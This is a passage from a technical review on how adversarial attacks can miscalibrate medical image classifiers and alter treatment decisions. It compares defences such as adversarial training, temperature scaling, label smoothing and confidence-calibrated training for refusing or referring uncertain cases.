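The patient's overall risk is 5.6%, the average of the last column weighted by the probabilities. If the software reported only the label "reflux", the risk would appear to be 0.1%. Aortic dissection has a probability of only 4% but contributes 2 of the 5.6 percentage points.

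Suppose an attacker moved the 30% from the three dangerous causes to muscle or joint pain. Reflux would still be the predicted class, at 52%, but the calculated risk would drop to 0.1%. Accuracy and top-label ECE would stay the same. Moving only the 4% for aortic dissection would lower the calculated risk to 3.6%.

Raising the confidence can have the same effect. In another invented example from Humpherys and Jones, a classifier assigns a breast image to a category of BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. It gives 70% to "probably benign", where 1% of lesions are cancers, and 30% to "low suspicion", where 6% are, so the calculated risk of cancer is 2.5%. If a clinic investigated every lesion with a risk above 2%, an attack that raised the confidence in "probably benign" from 70% to 85% would lower the calculated risk to 1.75%, and the clinic would not investigate.

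### Net benefit

Net benefit adds up the gains and losses from a decision rule over a whole group of patients:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients, $TP$ (true positives) is the number of sick patients the rule selects for treatment, and $FP$ (false positives) is the number of well patients it selects. The weight $t/(1-t)$ equals $C/B$, the harm of an unnecessary treatment divided by the benefit of a necessary one. At a threshold of 10%, the weight is 1/9, so the harm of nine unnecessary treatments equals the benefit of one necessary treatment.

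Consider 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick, and an attack that lowers their predicted risks:

| Rule | Sick patients treated | Well patients treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, clean inputs | 90 | 270 | 0.060 |
| Classifier, attacked inputs | 50 | 120 | 0.037 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On clean inputs, the net benefit is 0.090 − 0.270/9 = 0.060, equivalent to treating 60 sick patients per 1,000 and no well ones. After the attack, it falls to 0.050 − 0.120/9 = 0.037. In every 1,000 patients, 40 more sick patients go untreated, but 150 more well patients avoid unnecessary treatment, which is worth about 17 necessary treatments. The net loss is therefore equivalent to leaving about 23 more sick patients untreated.

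A hospital that measured only the share of correct decisions would see an improvement after the attack. On clean inputs, the rule treats 90 sick patients and leaves 630 well ones untreated, so 72% of its decisions are correct. After the attack, 83% are correct, because the rule treats fewer well patients, who far outnumber sick ones. However, 40 of the 190 patients who lost their treatment are sick, a rate of 21%, which is more than twice the threshold for treatment.

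### Evidence from models in clinical use

Models can mislead doctors in the same way without any attack. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) compare two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, both validated on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.771. The NICE Framingham model ranked patients slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776, but overestimated their risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Overestimating risk can therefore cause a lot of unnecessary treatment when many patients have risks near the threshold.

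Van Calster and colleagues argue that wrong probabilities do harm even when nobody applies a threshold. Their example is a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth. An overestimate gives couples false hope and may expose a woman to side effects for a smaller chance of success than she believed.

A model's scores can behave differently from one hospital to another. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, has a model that scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that several outside validations of the first version, released in 2018, found poor ranking and poor calibration. They tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, after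 each system had adjusted the model to its own past patients. The AUROC, a measure of ranking, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. But the cutoff needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another.

At MetroHealth in Cleveland, that cutoff was 35, and 20% of the patients who reached it developed sepsis. If a score of 35 meant a 35% risk, at least 35% of them should have developed it. At the other three systems, the percentage who developed sepsis was also below the cutoff: 13% for a cutoff of 14, 26% for 29 and 25% for 37. Another validation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found sepsis in 14.5% of patients who reached a score of 25. Epic may not intend the score as a percentage, but a doctor who reads it as one will overestimate the risk.

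When every score in that validation was evaluated separately, rather than one result per hospital stay, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. By the threshold formula, responding to every alert is worthwhile only if the benefit of responding to a true alert is at least 24 times the harm of responding to a false one. That might hold for a quick look at the patient, but it is much harder to justify for a course of antibiotics.

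Researchers often do not check calibration. Eggleton and colleagues found seven studies that used deep learning for the early diagnosis of aortic dissection, and only one of them assessed calibration. That is a small sample, but Van Calster and colleagues cite larger systematic reviews in which calibration was assessed far less often than ranking. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery, reports that machine-learning studies across medicine omit calibration more often than any other performance measure. Checks after a model goes into use are even rarer, according to *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*. Without a record of a model's normal calibration, a hospital would struggle to notice that an attack had changed it.

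### How people respond to a displayed probability

The calculations above assume that doctors follow the predicted risk. In practice they can overrule it, so the damage from a false probability also depends on how much they rely on it.

The clearest test of miscalibration itself did not involve clinicians. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60% (underconfident), 70% (calibrated) or 80% (overconfident). People adopted wrong suggestions at a higher rate with the overconfident AI than with the calibrated one (41% against 28%), and rejected right suggestions at a higher rate with the underconfident AI (83% against 73%). Their accuracy improved by 11.9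 percentage points with the calibrated AI, 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one.

Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one noticed that its confidence was miscalibrated. In a second experiment, with 126 other people, Li and colleagues told participants how the AI was miscalibrated and gave them feedback on each practice task. About three quarters then recognised the problem, and they adopted fewer wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI. But they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of the right ones, so their results did not improve significantly. A hospital that warned its staff about unreliable scores might have the same difficulty, although doctors know far more about their patients than these participants knew about the photographs.

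Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave doctors false risk estimates directly. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each resident was randomly shown either a plausible estimate or one 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. False estimates reduced the share of correct management decisions from 84.0% to 67.3%. Nearly all of the decline came from the ten residents in their first three years, whose share fell from 77.3% to 45.3% overall and from 92% to 48% on cancers. The ten senior residents' share barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

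Each estimate came with a written interpretation, so the number alone may have had less influence. The residents also read text instead of images. The errors were much larger than the 7-point change in the earlier example, from 15% to 8%. The senior residents evidently noticed that something was wrong, since they rated their confidence in the false estimates at 1 out of 5, compared with 5 for the plausible ones, but they might not notice the smaller change.

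In Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 28 US clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images with an AI that was about 81% accurate. When the AI displayed a confidence below 90%, clinicians trusted it less than when it displayed none (by 0.16 points on a five-point scale), agreed with it less (by 0.19 points) and took longer. According to the abstract, high confidence substantially increased trust, but the increase was small and could easily be chance (p = 0.169). High confidence also reportedly made diagnoses slightly less accurate. This is hard to accept, because the drop of 0.015 is reported as significant while a larger drop of 0.087, for low confidence, is reported as far from significant. All participants saw the conditions in the same order, and images with low confidence were probably harder, so the study cannot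 isolate the effect of the displayed number.

Even accurate uncertainty warnings do not always stop medical experts from accepting an AI's errors. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with an AI that displayed an uncertainty score, and they agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The score was correctly high for half of those wrong predictions and misleadingly low for the other half. Displayed uncertainty can also make doctors less cautious. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on MRI scans. When they could see the uncertainty, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The shorter review saves time if the uncertainty is accurate,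 but it could become a risk if an attacker made the uncertainty look low.

Doctors also follow wrong labels. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience therefore protected these readers less than it protected the senior residents in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study.

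Some doctors are less easily influenced by AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who had been wrong switched to the AI's correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases. Because they rarely changed their answers, an attack on the AI would do little damage, but the AI also did little good. A classifier that influences doctors enough to improve their decisions can also make those decisions worse. Inexperienced doctors, who have the most to gain from its help, seem to be the most exposed to this risk.

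### Whether ranking matters more than calibration

Developers could reasonably prioritize ranking patients well over calibration. If a model ranks patients well but overstates every risk, a hospital can recalibrate it or choose a different cutoff. Neither remedy helps a model that cannot tell sick patients from well ones. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested Epic's first sepsis model in two county emergency departments. It found that the model missed too many cases to be useful and that random alerts would have had similar specificity, sparing about the same share of well patients from an alert.

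Arguably, only the value of the decisions matters. Net benefit measures that value, and calibration is only one contributor to it. A calibrated model can be useless, like the program that gives everyone the average risk. Humpherys and Jones add that even a calibrated diagnosis can lead to a wrong estimate of the outcome. Their weighted average is correct only if patients with the same diagnosis face the same risk, whatever else their data show. If a scan shows an unusually severe embolism, the average risk for embolism is too low for that patient.

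These are good reasons to measure ranking and net benefit as well, but they don't make calibration optional. At every threshold, using a calibrated model gives at least as much net benefit as treating everyone or treating no one. The patients above the threshold really have risks above it, so treating them does more good than harm, and the patients below it really have lower risks, so leaving them untreated is also right. A miscalibrated model can do worse than both. Suppose a model reports a risk of 12% for 1,000 patients whose actual risk is 5%, and the threshold is 10%. The hospital treats all of them, for a net benefit of 0.05 − 0.95/9, or about −0.056, whereas treating none of them would have given a net benefit of 0.

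The two cardiovascular models differed by only 0.005 in AUROC, which gave doctors almost no basis for choosing between them. But the worse-calibrated model overestimated risk, so it led to nearly twice as many men being selected for treatment. The hospital could have corrected this with a new cutoff because the overestimate applied to the whole population.

Suppose instead that an attack affects only some patients and lowers the logit of each one's predicted risk by the same amount, enough to turn 15% into 8%. The ranking among the attacked patients stays the same, so their AUROC does not change, and lowering the treatment cutoff from 10% to 5.2% would restore all of their original decisions. But good ranking alone is not enough to correct the hospital's decisions, because no single cutoff or relabelling of the scores suits both attacked and unattacked patients. At a cutoff of 5.2%, the hospital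 would also treat unattacked patients with real risks between 5.2% and 10%, who on average lose more than they gain from treatment.

### What reporting guidelines and regulations ask for

TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, covers calibration. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children*, a study that used machine learning to identify children with leg pain, states that the guideline already requires studies to report calibration as well as ranking. The study's own results illustrate why, since its main model ranked the children very well but its higher predicted risks were too extreme, even after recalibration. Wong and colleagues also followed TRIPOD+AI and published calibration plots for all four health systems in a supplement. A reporting guideline can reveal miscalibration, but it does not set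 a limit on how large it may be.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. It calls for developers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them and, where appropriate, to take measures against inputs designed to make a model err. It does not mention calibration. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. Its examples of security threats include altered inputs that cause wrong classifications. Both texts describe the danger mainly as a wrong answer, so it is less clear how they would apply to an attack that lowers a patient's predicted risk from 15% to 8% without changing the label.

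## The case for securing the diagnosis first and recalibrating afterwards

Researchers disagree about what a defence against adversarial attacks should do. Some want it to keep the diagnosis right under attack, so that developers can correct the confidence afterwards. Others want it to lower the confidence on suspect inputs, so that a clinician takes over the case. Still others want a certificate, a mathematical limit on how badly any attack within a given budget can miscalibrate the model.

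The case for securing the diagnosis first is that a wrong diagnosis does more harm than a wrong confidence score and is harder to repair. When Finlayson and colleagues attacked their pneumothorax classifier with white-box PGD, its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 0%. Better confidence scores could not have fixed this, because a two-class model's confidence in its chosen diagnosis cannot fall below 50%, and every diagnosis was wrong. In the invented example of 1,000 attacked images, recalibration could remove only 0.04 of the 0.174 that the attack added to the Brier score, and removing the rest would require a model that classifies attacked images more accurately.

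Securing the diagnosis first also saves work. Making a model robust means retraining the network, which changes all the raw outputs, so any recalibration done beforehand would be wasted. The simplest recalibration fits a single number, so it is easy to do afterwards.

An attack that lowers a predicted risk from 15% to 8% can reverse a treatment decision without changing the label. But if an attacker can push a model from one class to the other, the model's predicted risks are not stable either, so stabilizing the label is a necessary first step.

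### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training solves two problems at once:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack. For a training image $x$ with the correct label $y$, it looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss $L$ the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which looks for the weights $\theta$ that make this worst-case loss small on average. In practice, the two alternate:

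1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the model as it currently stands.
3. Give the model the attacked images with their correct labels, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated model.

The attack has to start afresh each time because perturbations that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones. This takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations every time a training image comes up. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so a stronger attack can still succeed against the finished model.

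A popular variant called TRADES uses the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for any difference between the model's probabilities on the clean image and on the attacked one. A weight, $\beta$, sets how much the penalty counts.

Training on attacked images tends to lower a model's confidence because the loss penalizes confident errors heavily. In a two-class task, the usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Suppose the model can get only 60% of a group of attacked images right. If it gives every prediction 99% confidence, its average loss is 1.85. If it gives every prediction 60% confidence, the loss is 0.67, the lowest possible when all predictions have the same confidence. Training therefore moves the model's confidence towards its accuracy under attack. Clean images lie close to the attacked ones, so some of this reduction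 in confidence carries over to them, and the model can end up underconfident on clean images.

That tendency has exceptions. A large network can learn its attacked training images so well that it becomes confident again, and then make more errors on new images than its confidence implies. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Its ECE on ordinary test images was 7.67%, nearly all of it from overconfidence, compared with 4.72% for an undefended network. Researchers still disagree about whether robust models are generally better calibrated.

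### Gains and losses on medical images

Dong and colleagues trained and attacked several medical classifiers under the same conditions. One task was to detect diabetic eye disease in Messidor, a set of 1,200 retinal photographs, 960 of which they used for training. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses. The attack is AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks that succeeds if any one of them changes the predicted label, and the budgets are measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the model gets wrong.

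| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 58.8 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 42.1 |
| TRADES | 62.1 | 58.3 | 46.3 | 25.4 |
| MART | 55.0 | 54.6 | 52.5 | 49.2 |

At 8/255, PGD training raised accuracy on attacked images by 42.1 percentage points and lowered it on clean ones by 12.5. If attacks struck at random, the defended model would make more correct diagnoses overall only if more than 23% of the hospital's images were attacked (12.5 / (42.1 + 12.5)), which is a very high rate. An attacker would presumably pick the cases where an error benefits them most, so counting correct diagnoses may undervalue the defence. Even so, 12.5 points on clean images is a large loss to accept for protection against an attack that may never come.

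On the harder task of grading the eye disease into four classes, PGD training lowered the same network's clean accuracy less, from 50.0% to 46.7%. A wide 28-layer network got 63.7% of clean images right after ordinary training and 61.2% after a form of adversarial training called HAT, which raised its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 0% to 43.9%. By the same calculation, HAT would raise overall accuracy once about 5% of images were attacked.

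Chest radiographs were a partial exception. Dong and colleagues measured how well models ranked patients for 14 chest diseases, and adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 raised the AUROC on clean images from 0.710 to 0.736. They suggest that small perturbations add variety to the training data, which helps because chest radiographs look so alike. Under a PGD attack at 1/255, the defended model's AUROC was 0.659, compared with 0.233 for the undefended one. At 8/255, the AUROCs were 0.304 and 0.117. An AUROC below 0.5 means that sick patients mostly received lower scores than healthy ones, so the defence had hardly secured the diagnosis at that budget.

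Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, plausibly because it discourages a model from relying on nonrobust features, which are image patterns that help to predict the disease but that a faint perturbation can erase or fake. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses TRADES to do this, which makes the model harder to fool but also takes away real evidence. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) likewise describes a loss of clean performance as the usual result of adversarial training. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), theorists have worked out the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy exactly for linear models.

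Dong and colleagues measured their classifiers' accuracy and AUROC but not their calibration. Their benchmark therefore supports the claim that adversarial training can stabilize medical labels, at least against small perturbations, but it does not test whether the classifiers' confidence is easy to recalibrate afterwards.

### Temperature scaling

The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides every raw output by one number, the temperature $T$, before softmax:

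$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The radiograph with raw outputs of 2.0 for pneumothorax and 0.6 for no finding had a confidence of 80%. With a temperature of 2, the outputs become 1.0 and 0.3, and the confidence drops to 67%. With a temperature of 0.5, they become 4.0 and 1.2, and the confidence rises to 94%. Pneumothorax has the higher output in every case because dividing both outputs by the same positive number does not change their order.

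Developers choose $T$ by picking the value that gives the lowest loss on a validation set of labelled images kept out of training. This works well for the little computation it needs. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that temperature scaling reduced an undefended network's ECE from 2.49% to 0.80% on CIFAR-10, and from 6.11% to 4.26% on CIFAR-100. However, it cannot make a model more robust, because it leaves the predicted label for each input unchanged. A label attack that worked before works just as well afterwards, which is another reason to secure the label during training.

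The best temperature depends on the validation set. The invented classifier from the earlier example gave every image a confidence of 0.95 or 0.75. It was calibrated on clean images, but its accuracy was 0.20 below its confidence on attacked ones. If its task has two classes, the temperature with the lowest loss can be calculated for different validation sets:

| Validation set | Fitted temperature | 0.95 and 0.75 become | ECE, clean | ECE, attacked |
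|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 1.00 | 0.95 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1% attacked | 1.01 | 0.95 and 0.75 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| Half attacked | 1.6 | 0.86 and 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| All attacked | 3.0 | 0.73 and 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

If 1% of the validation images are attacked, which might be a pessimistic guess for a hospital, the fitted temperature is almost the same as one fitted to clean images and does not correct the scores of patients whose images were attacked. Fitting the temperature only to attacked images nearly corrects their scores but miscalibrates those of clean images. A small calibration error of 0.03 remains on the attacked images because a single temperature shrinks high and low scores in a fixed pattern that the true errors do not follow.

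The ECE can understate the harm to clean patients. A temperature above 1 pulls all risks towards 50%, so it raises low ones. For a patient with a correct risk of 5%, the temperature of 1.6 gives a predicted risk of 14%, and the temperature of 3.0 gives 27%. If doctors treat above 10%, either setting would lead them to treat every clean patient this model assesses, unless the hospital raised its cutoff.

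If a defended model is underconfident on clean images, the temperature fitted on those images is below 1, so recalibration also raises the model's confidence on attacked images. Hekler and colleagues saw the same effect with corrupted photographs.

### Softer labels for easily attacked images

In 2020, Qin and colleagues tried to build the correction into training. They had noticed that models were poorly calibrated on the inputs easiest to attack, even before anyone attacked them. They measured the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changed the label of each test image and split the images into ten equal groups by that distance. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the model was most overconfident on the images that needed the smallest perturbations, and its ECE was close to zero on those that needed the largest. The general trend also appeared on ImageNet, although the model was fairly well calibrated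 on the images that were easiest to attack.

A likely reason is that these images lie near the boundary between two classes. A model should be unsure about them, but ordinary training demands 100% for the correct class on every image. Label smoothing relaxes this demand by moving a share $\epsilon$ of the target probability from the correct class to all $Z$ classes equally, which leaves the correct class with

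$$\tilde p = 1 - \epsilon + \frac{\epsilon}{Z}$$

Qin and colleagues' method, AR-AdaLS, sets a different amount of smoothing for each group. It sorts the training and validation images into ten groups by how easy they are to attack, and starts with a target of 1 for the correct class everywhere. After each pass through the training data, it compares confidence with accuracy in every validation group $r$ and corrects the target for the matching training group:

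$$\tilde p_r \leftarrow \tilde p_r - \alpha\,(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the speed of the correction. Suppose the most easily attacked validation images have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the target for the matching training images falls from 1 to 0.95. With ten classes, the other nine share the remaining 0.05. Groups that are already calibrated keep their targets.

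This lowered the ECE to 0.64% on CIFAR-10 and 2.27% on CIFAR-100, both better than temperature scaling. The advantage over ordinary training was larger on corrupted photographs, where the average ECE across 19 kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10 fell from 16.7% to 6.4%.

These results show that measuring robustness can help to calibrate a model. But AR-AdaLS trains only on clean images and is not designed to protect the label from attack, so a hospital that adopted it would still need a defence. Qin and colleagues tested its calibration on clean and corrupted inputs, not on attacked ones.

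### Training for robustness and calibration together

More recent methods pursue both aims during training. LiST, the method of Chiron and colleagues, limits how strongly the network can react to a change in its input. The limit, called a Lipschitz constant and written $L$, guarantees that a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $\varepsilon$ moves the raw outputs by at most $L\varepsilon$. Dividing the outputs by a temperature $T$ also divides this constant by $T$. After each pass through the data, LiST therefore fits a temperature on held-out images and uses it to reset the limit for the next pass:

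$$L_{\text{next}} = \frac{L}{T}$$

The limit tightens when the model is overconfident ($T$ above 1) and loosens when it is underconfident. Training stops when the limit has settled, which happens when $T$ is close to 1 and the model needs no further recalibration. The developers can then return the held-out images to the training set, which is useful in medicine because labelled images are scarce.

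The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with AutoAttack run at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The second LiST model uses an extra setting that favours robustness.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ECE | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.95 | 4.72 | 0.28 |
| PGD training | 86.99 | 7.67 | 61.88 |
| LiST | 86.59 | 0.79 | 43.29 |
| LiST, favouring robustness | 76.93 | 1.17 | 53.04 |

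LiST is far better calibrated than PGD training but misclassifies many more attacked images. Someone who puts the diagnosis first would keep the PGD-trained model and recalibrate it. Its calibration errors are nearly all overconfidence, the kind that a temperature above 1 corrects best. Chiron and colleagues recalibrated none of their comparison models because they wanted to see what training alone achieves, so their experiment does not show whether LiST would beat PGD training followed by recalibration. The ECE figures also appear to describe ordinary test images, and confidence under attack could be quite different.

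In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared six forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They found that gains in robust accuracy did not reliably make models better at assigning lower confidence to wrong answers than to right ones. One method averaged 69.90% accuracy over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 68.05% for standard adversarial training, but was slightly worse at separating errors from correct answers. Recalibration may not be able to fix this problem. In a two-class task, temperature scaling does not change the order of the confidences, so it cannot restore a separation that training has lost.

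In Sournac and colleagues' method, EV-AT, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. Each class's share of the evidence gives its probability, and the total indicates how sure the model is. Training penalizes any change in the evidence between a clean image and its attacked version. Average accuracy rose to 71.84%, compared with 70.29% for the earlier method that best balanced accuracy and uncertainty, and EV-AT also separated errors from correct predictions better. The main measure reflects ranking and accuracy, not calibration, so EV-AT might still need temperature scaling afterwards.

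Other attempts are less complete. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, add training images perturbed so that they keep the right label but with lower confidence. They report that this matches the robustness of PGD training and improves calibration, but the paper is an unfinished draft with two empty results tables. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, use the network's last layer as the calibrator and train it with the other layers, without a separate calibration set. They aim for accuracy and calibration but don't include a defence against attacks.

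### Whether one temperature can serve clean and attacked images

One objection to recalibrating afterwards is that a single temperature cannot suit both clean and attacked images, as the invented classifier shows. The best reply is that the size of this conflict depends on how much an attack can still lower accuracy, and adversarial training reduces that loss.

If average confidence is the same on clean and attacked images, the ECEs of the two sets must add up to at least the difference in their accuracies. On Messidor, at a budget of 1/255, that difference is 58.5 percentage points for the undefended model and only 1.3 for the PGD-trained one. A hospital using the PGD-trained model could fit the temperature on clean images, which are easy to collect and make up nearly all its work, and might lose very little calibration on attacked ones. Some loss is still possible, because 1.3 points is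 only the minimum for the sum of the two ECEs.

The reply fails at 8/255 because the PGD-trained model is right on 42.1% of attacked images, but no temperature can bring its confidence below 50%, so its ECE there is at least 7.9 points. MART has a smaller difference between clean and attacked accuracy, but a small difference doesn't by itself make a model accurate, since a program that gave every patient the same label would have none. MART's difference is 5.8 points partly because it gets only 55% of the clean images right.

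The reply also holds only if the attacker is trying to change the label. A calibration attack can undo a careful recalibration, and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that attacks on a model's uncertainty exposed poor calibration in an adversarially trained network that had seemed robust to standard attacks. Fitting a temperature on clean images after adversarial training is therefore reasonable for a hospital that expects small label attacks, provided it also checks how much accuracy it has given up on patients whose images aren't attacked.

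## The case for lowering confidence on suspect inputs and referring them to a clinician

The PGD-trained classifier in Dong and colleagues' benchmark correctly diagnosed only 42.1% of retinal photographs attacked at a perturbation budget of 8/255. A hospital could still use such a model if its confidence dropped on the images it got wrong, because a clinician would take over whenever confidence was low. The perturbation is usually too faint to see, so the clinician would read the attacked image much as they would the original.

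Referral is also easier to train for than a correct diagnosis under attack. Developers only have to train the network to give low confidence when an image departs from the clean ones. Keeping the diagnosis correct requires training it to give the right answer for every perturbation within the budget, which usually reduces accuracy on clean images. Training for referral could also help against attacks that the developers did not foresee, such as those with a larger budget or a different norm.

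The case depends on the model's confidence falling when it is wrong, which ordinary training does not ensure. Under attack, Finlayson and colleagues' pneumothorax classifier assigned full confidence to diagnoses that were all wrong.

### Training for low confidence on attacked images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, changed the answer that the network learns to give for attacked images. Standard adversarial training demands 100% for the correct class on every attacked image. Their method, CCAT, demands less as the perturbation grows, until the target is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability:

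$$\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

Here $\text{onehot}(y)$ puts all the probability on the correct class, $K$ is the number of classes, and a larger $\rho$ makes the target flatten faster as the perturbation grows. Stutz and colleagues used $\rho = 10$. In a two-class task, if a perturbation to a radiograph with a pneumothorax uses a tenth of the budget, then $\lambda = 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, and the target for pneumothorax is 0.35 + 0.65/2, or about 67%. At half the budget, the target is within a tenth of a percentage point of 50%.

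Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels, so the network still has to learn the diagnoses. For the other half, the attack searches for the perturbation that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class. Confident errors are the dangerous ones because a wrong answer with low confidence would go to a clinician anyway.

Stutz and colleagues also show why this can reduce clean accuracy less than adversarial training does. Suppose two images have different correct labels but are so alike that each lies within the perturbation budget of the other. Adversarial training then pushes the classifier towards high confidence in both labels at the same point, so at best the classifier gets only the more common image right. If 70% of cases look like the first image and 30% like the second, it misclassifies 30% of cases. CCAT only requires equal confidence in every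 label at the edge of the budget, so the classifier can get both clean images right.

After training, Stutz and colleagues set a confidence threshold and rejected every prediction below it. They chose the threshold using only clean images, so that it rejected at most 1% of those the model had classified correctly. The threshold was about 0.6 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They set thresholds for the comparison models in the same way.

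The table gives the percentage error rate after rejection. An image counts as an error if any attack produced a wrong label that passed the threshold. The attacker may leave an image unchanged, so nearly every image stays in the calculation. The figures are therefore close to the share of all images on which an attacker could get a wrong label accepted. Both models were trained on half clean and half attacked images, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03.

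| Images | Attack | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 | 56.0 | 39.1 |
| House numbers | $\ell_\infty$, 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 |
| House numbers | $\ell_2$, 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.06 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 2 | 98.4 | 52.2 |

CCAT's clearest advantage is against the $\ell_2$ attacks, which neither model was trained on. Against the attack used in training, it did better than adversarial training on house numbers but worse on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, where its error rate was 7.4% compared with 1.7%. On clean CIFAR-10 images, before any rejection, CCAT misclassified 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training. These are good results for a method that needs only a few changed lines of code, but an error rate of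 68.4% would be unacceptable in a hospital.

### Low confidence in a correct diagnosis

CCAT sets its target confidence by the size of the perturbation, regardless of how often the model is right, so despite its name it does not aim for calibration on attacked images. Suppose a two-class model gives 1,000 attacked images a confidence of 55% each and still diagnoses 800 of them correctly. Its ECE on those images is 0.25, all of it from underconfidence. The defence has created this calibration error, which an equally accurate robust model with 80% confidence would not have had.

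Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) make a similar argument for robustness over uncertainty in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*. They argue that people classify a perturbed image correctly because the perturbation has no meaning for them, so the best model would also classify it correctly. On this view, referral is a fallback for models that are not good enough to do this.

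The underconfidence could do a lot of harm if the software shows the clinician the probability, because flattening the output raises low predicted risks, as a high temperature does. It does little harm if the clinician never sees the probability, so a system that refers a case should withhold its predicted risk.

One can then ask for calibration only among the cases that the system accepts. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, define this condition for a model $f$ that predicts risk and a selector $g$ that accepts a case ($g = 1$) or rejects it ($g = 0$):

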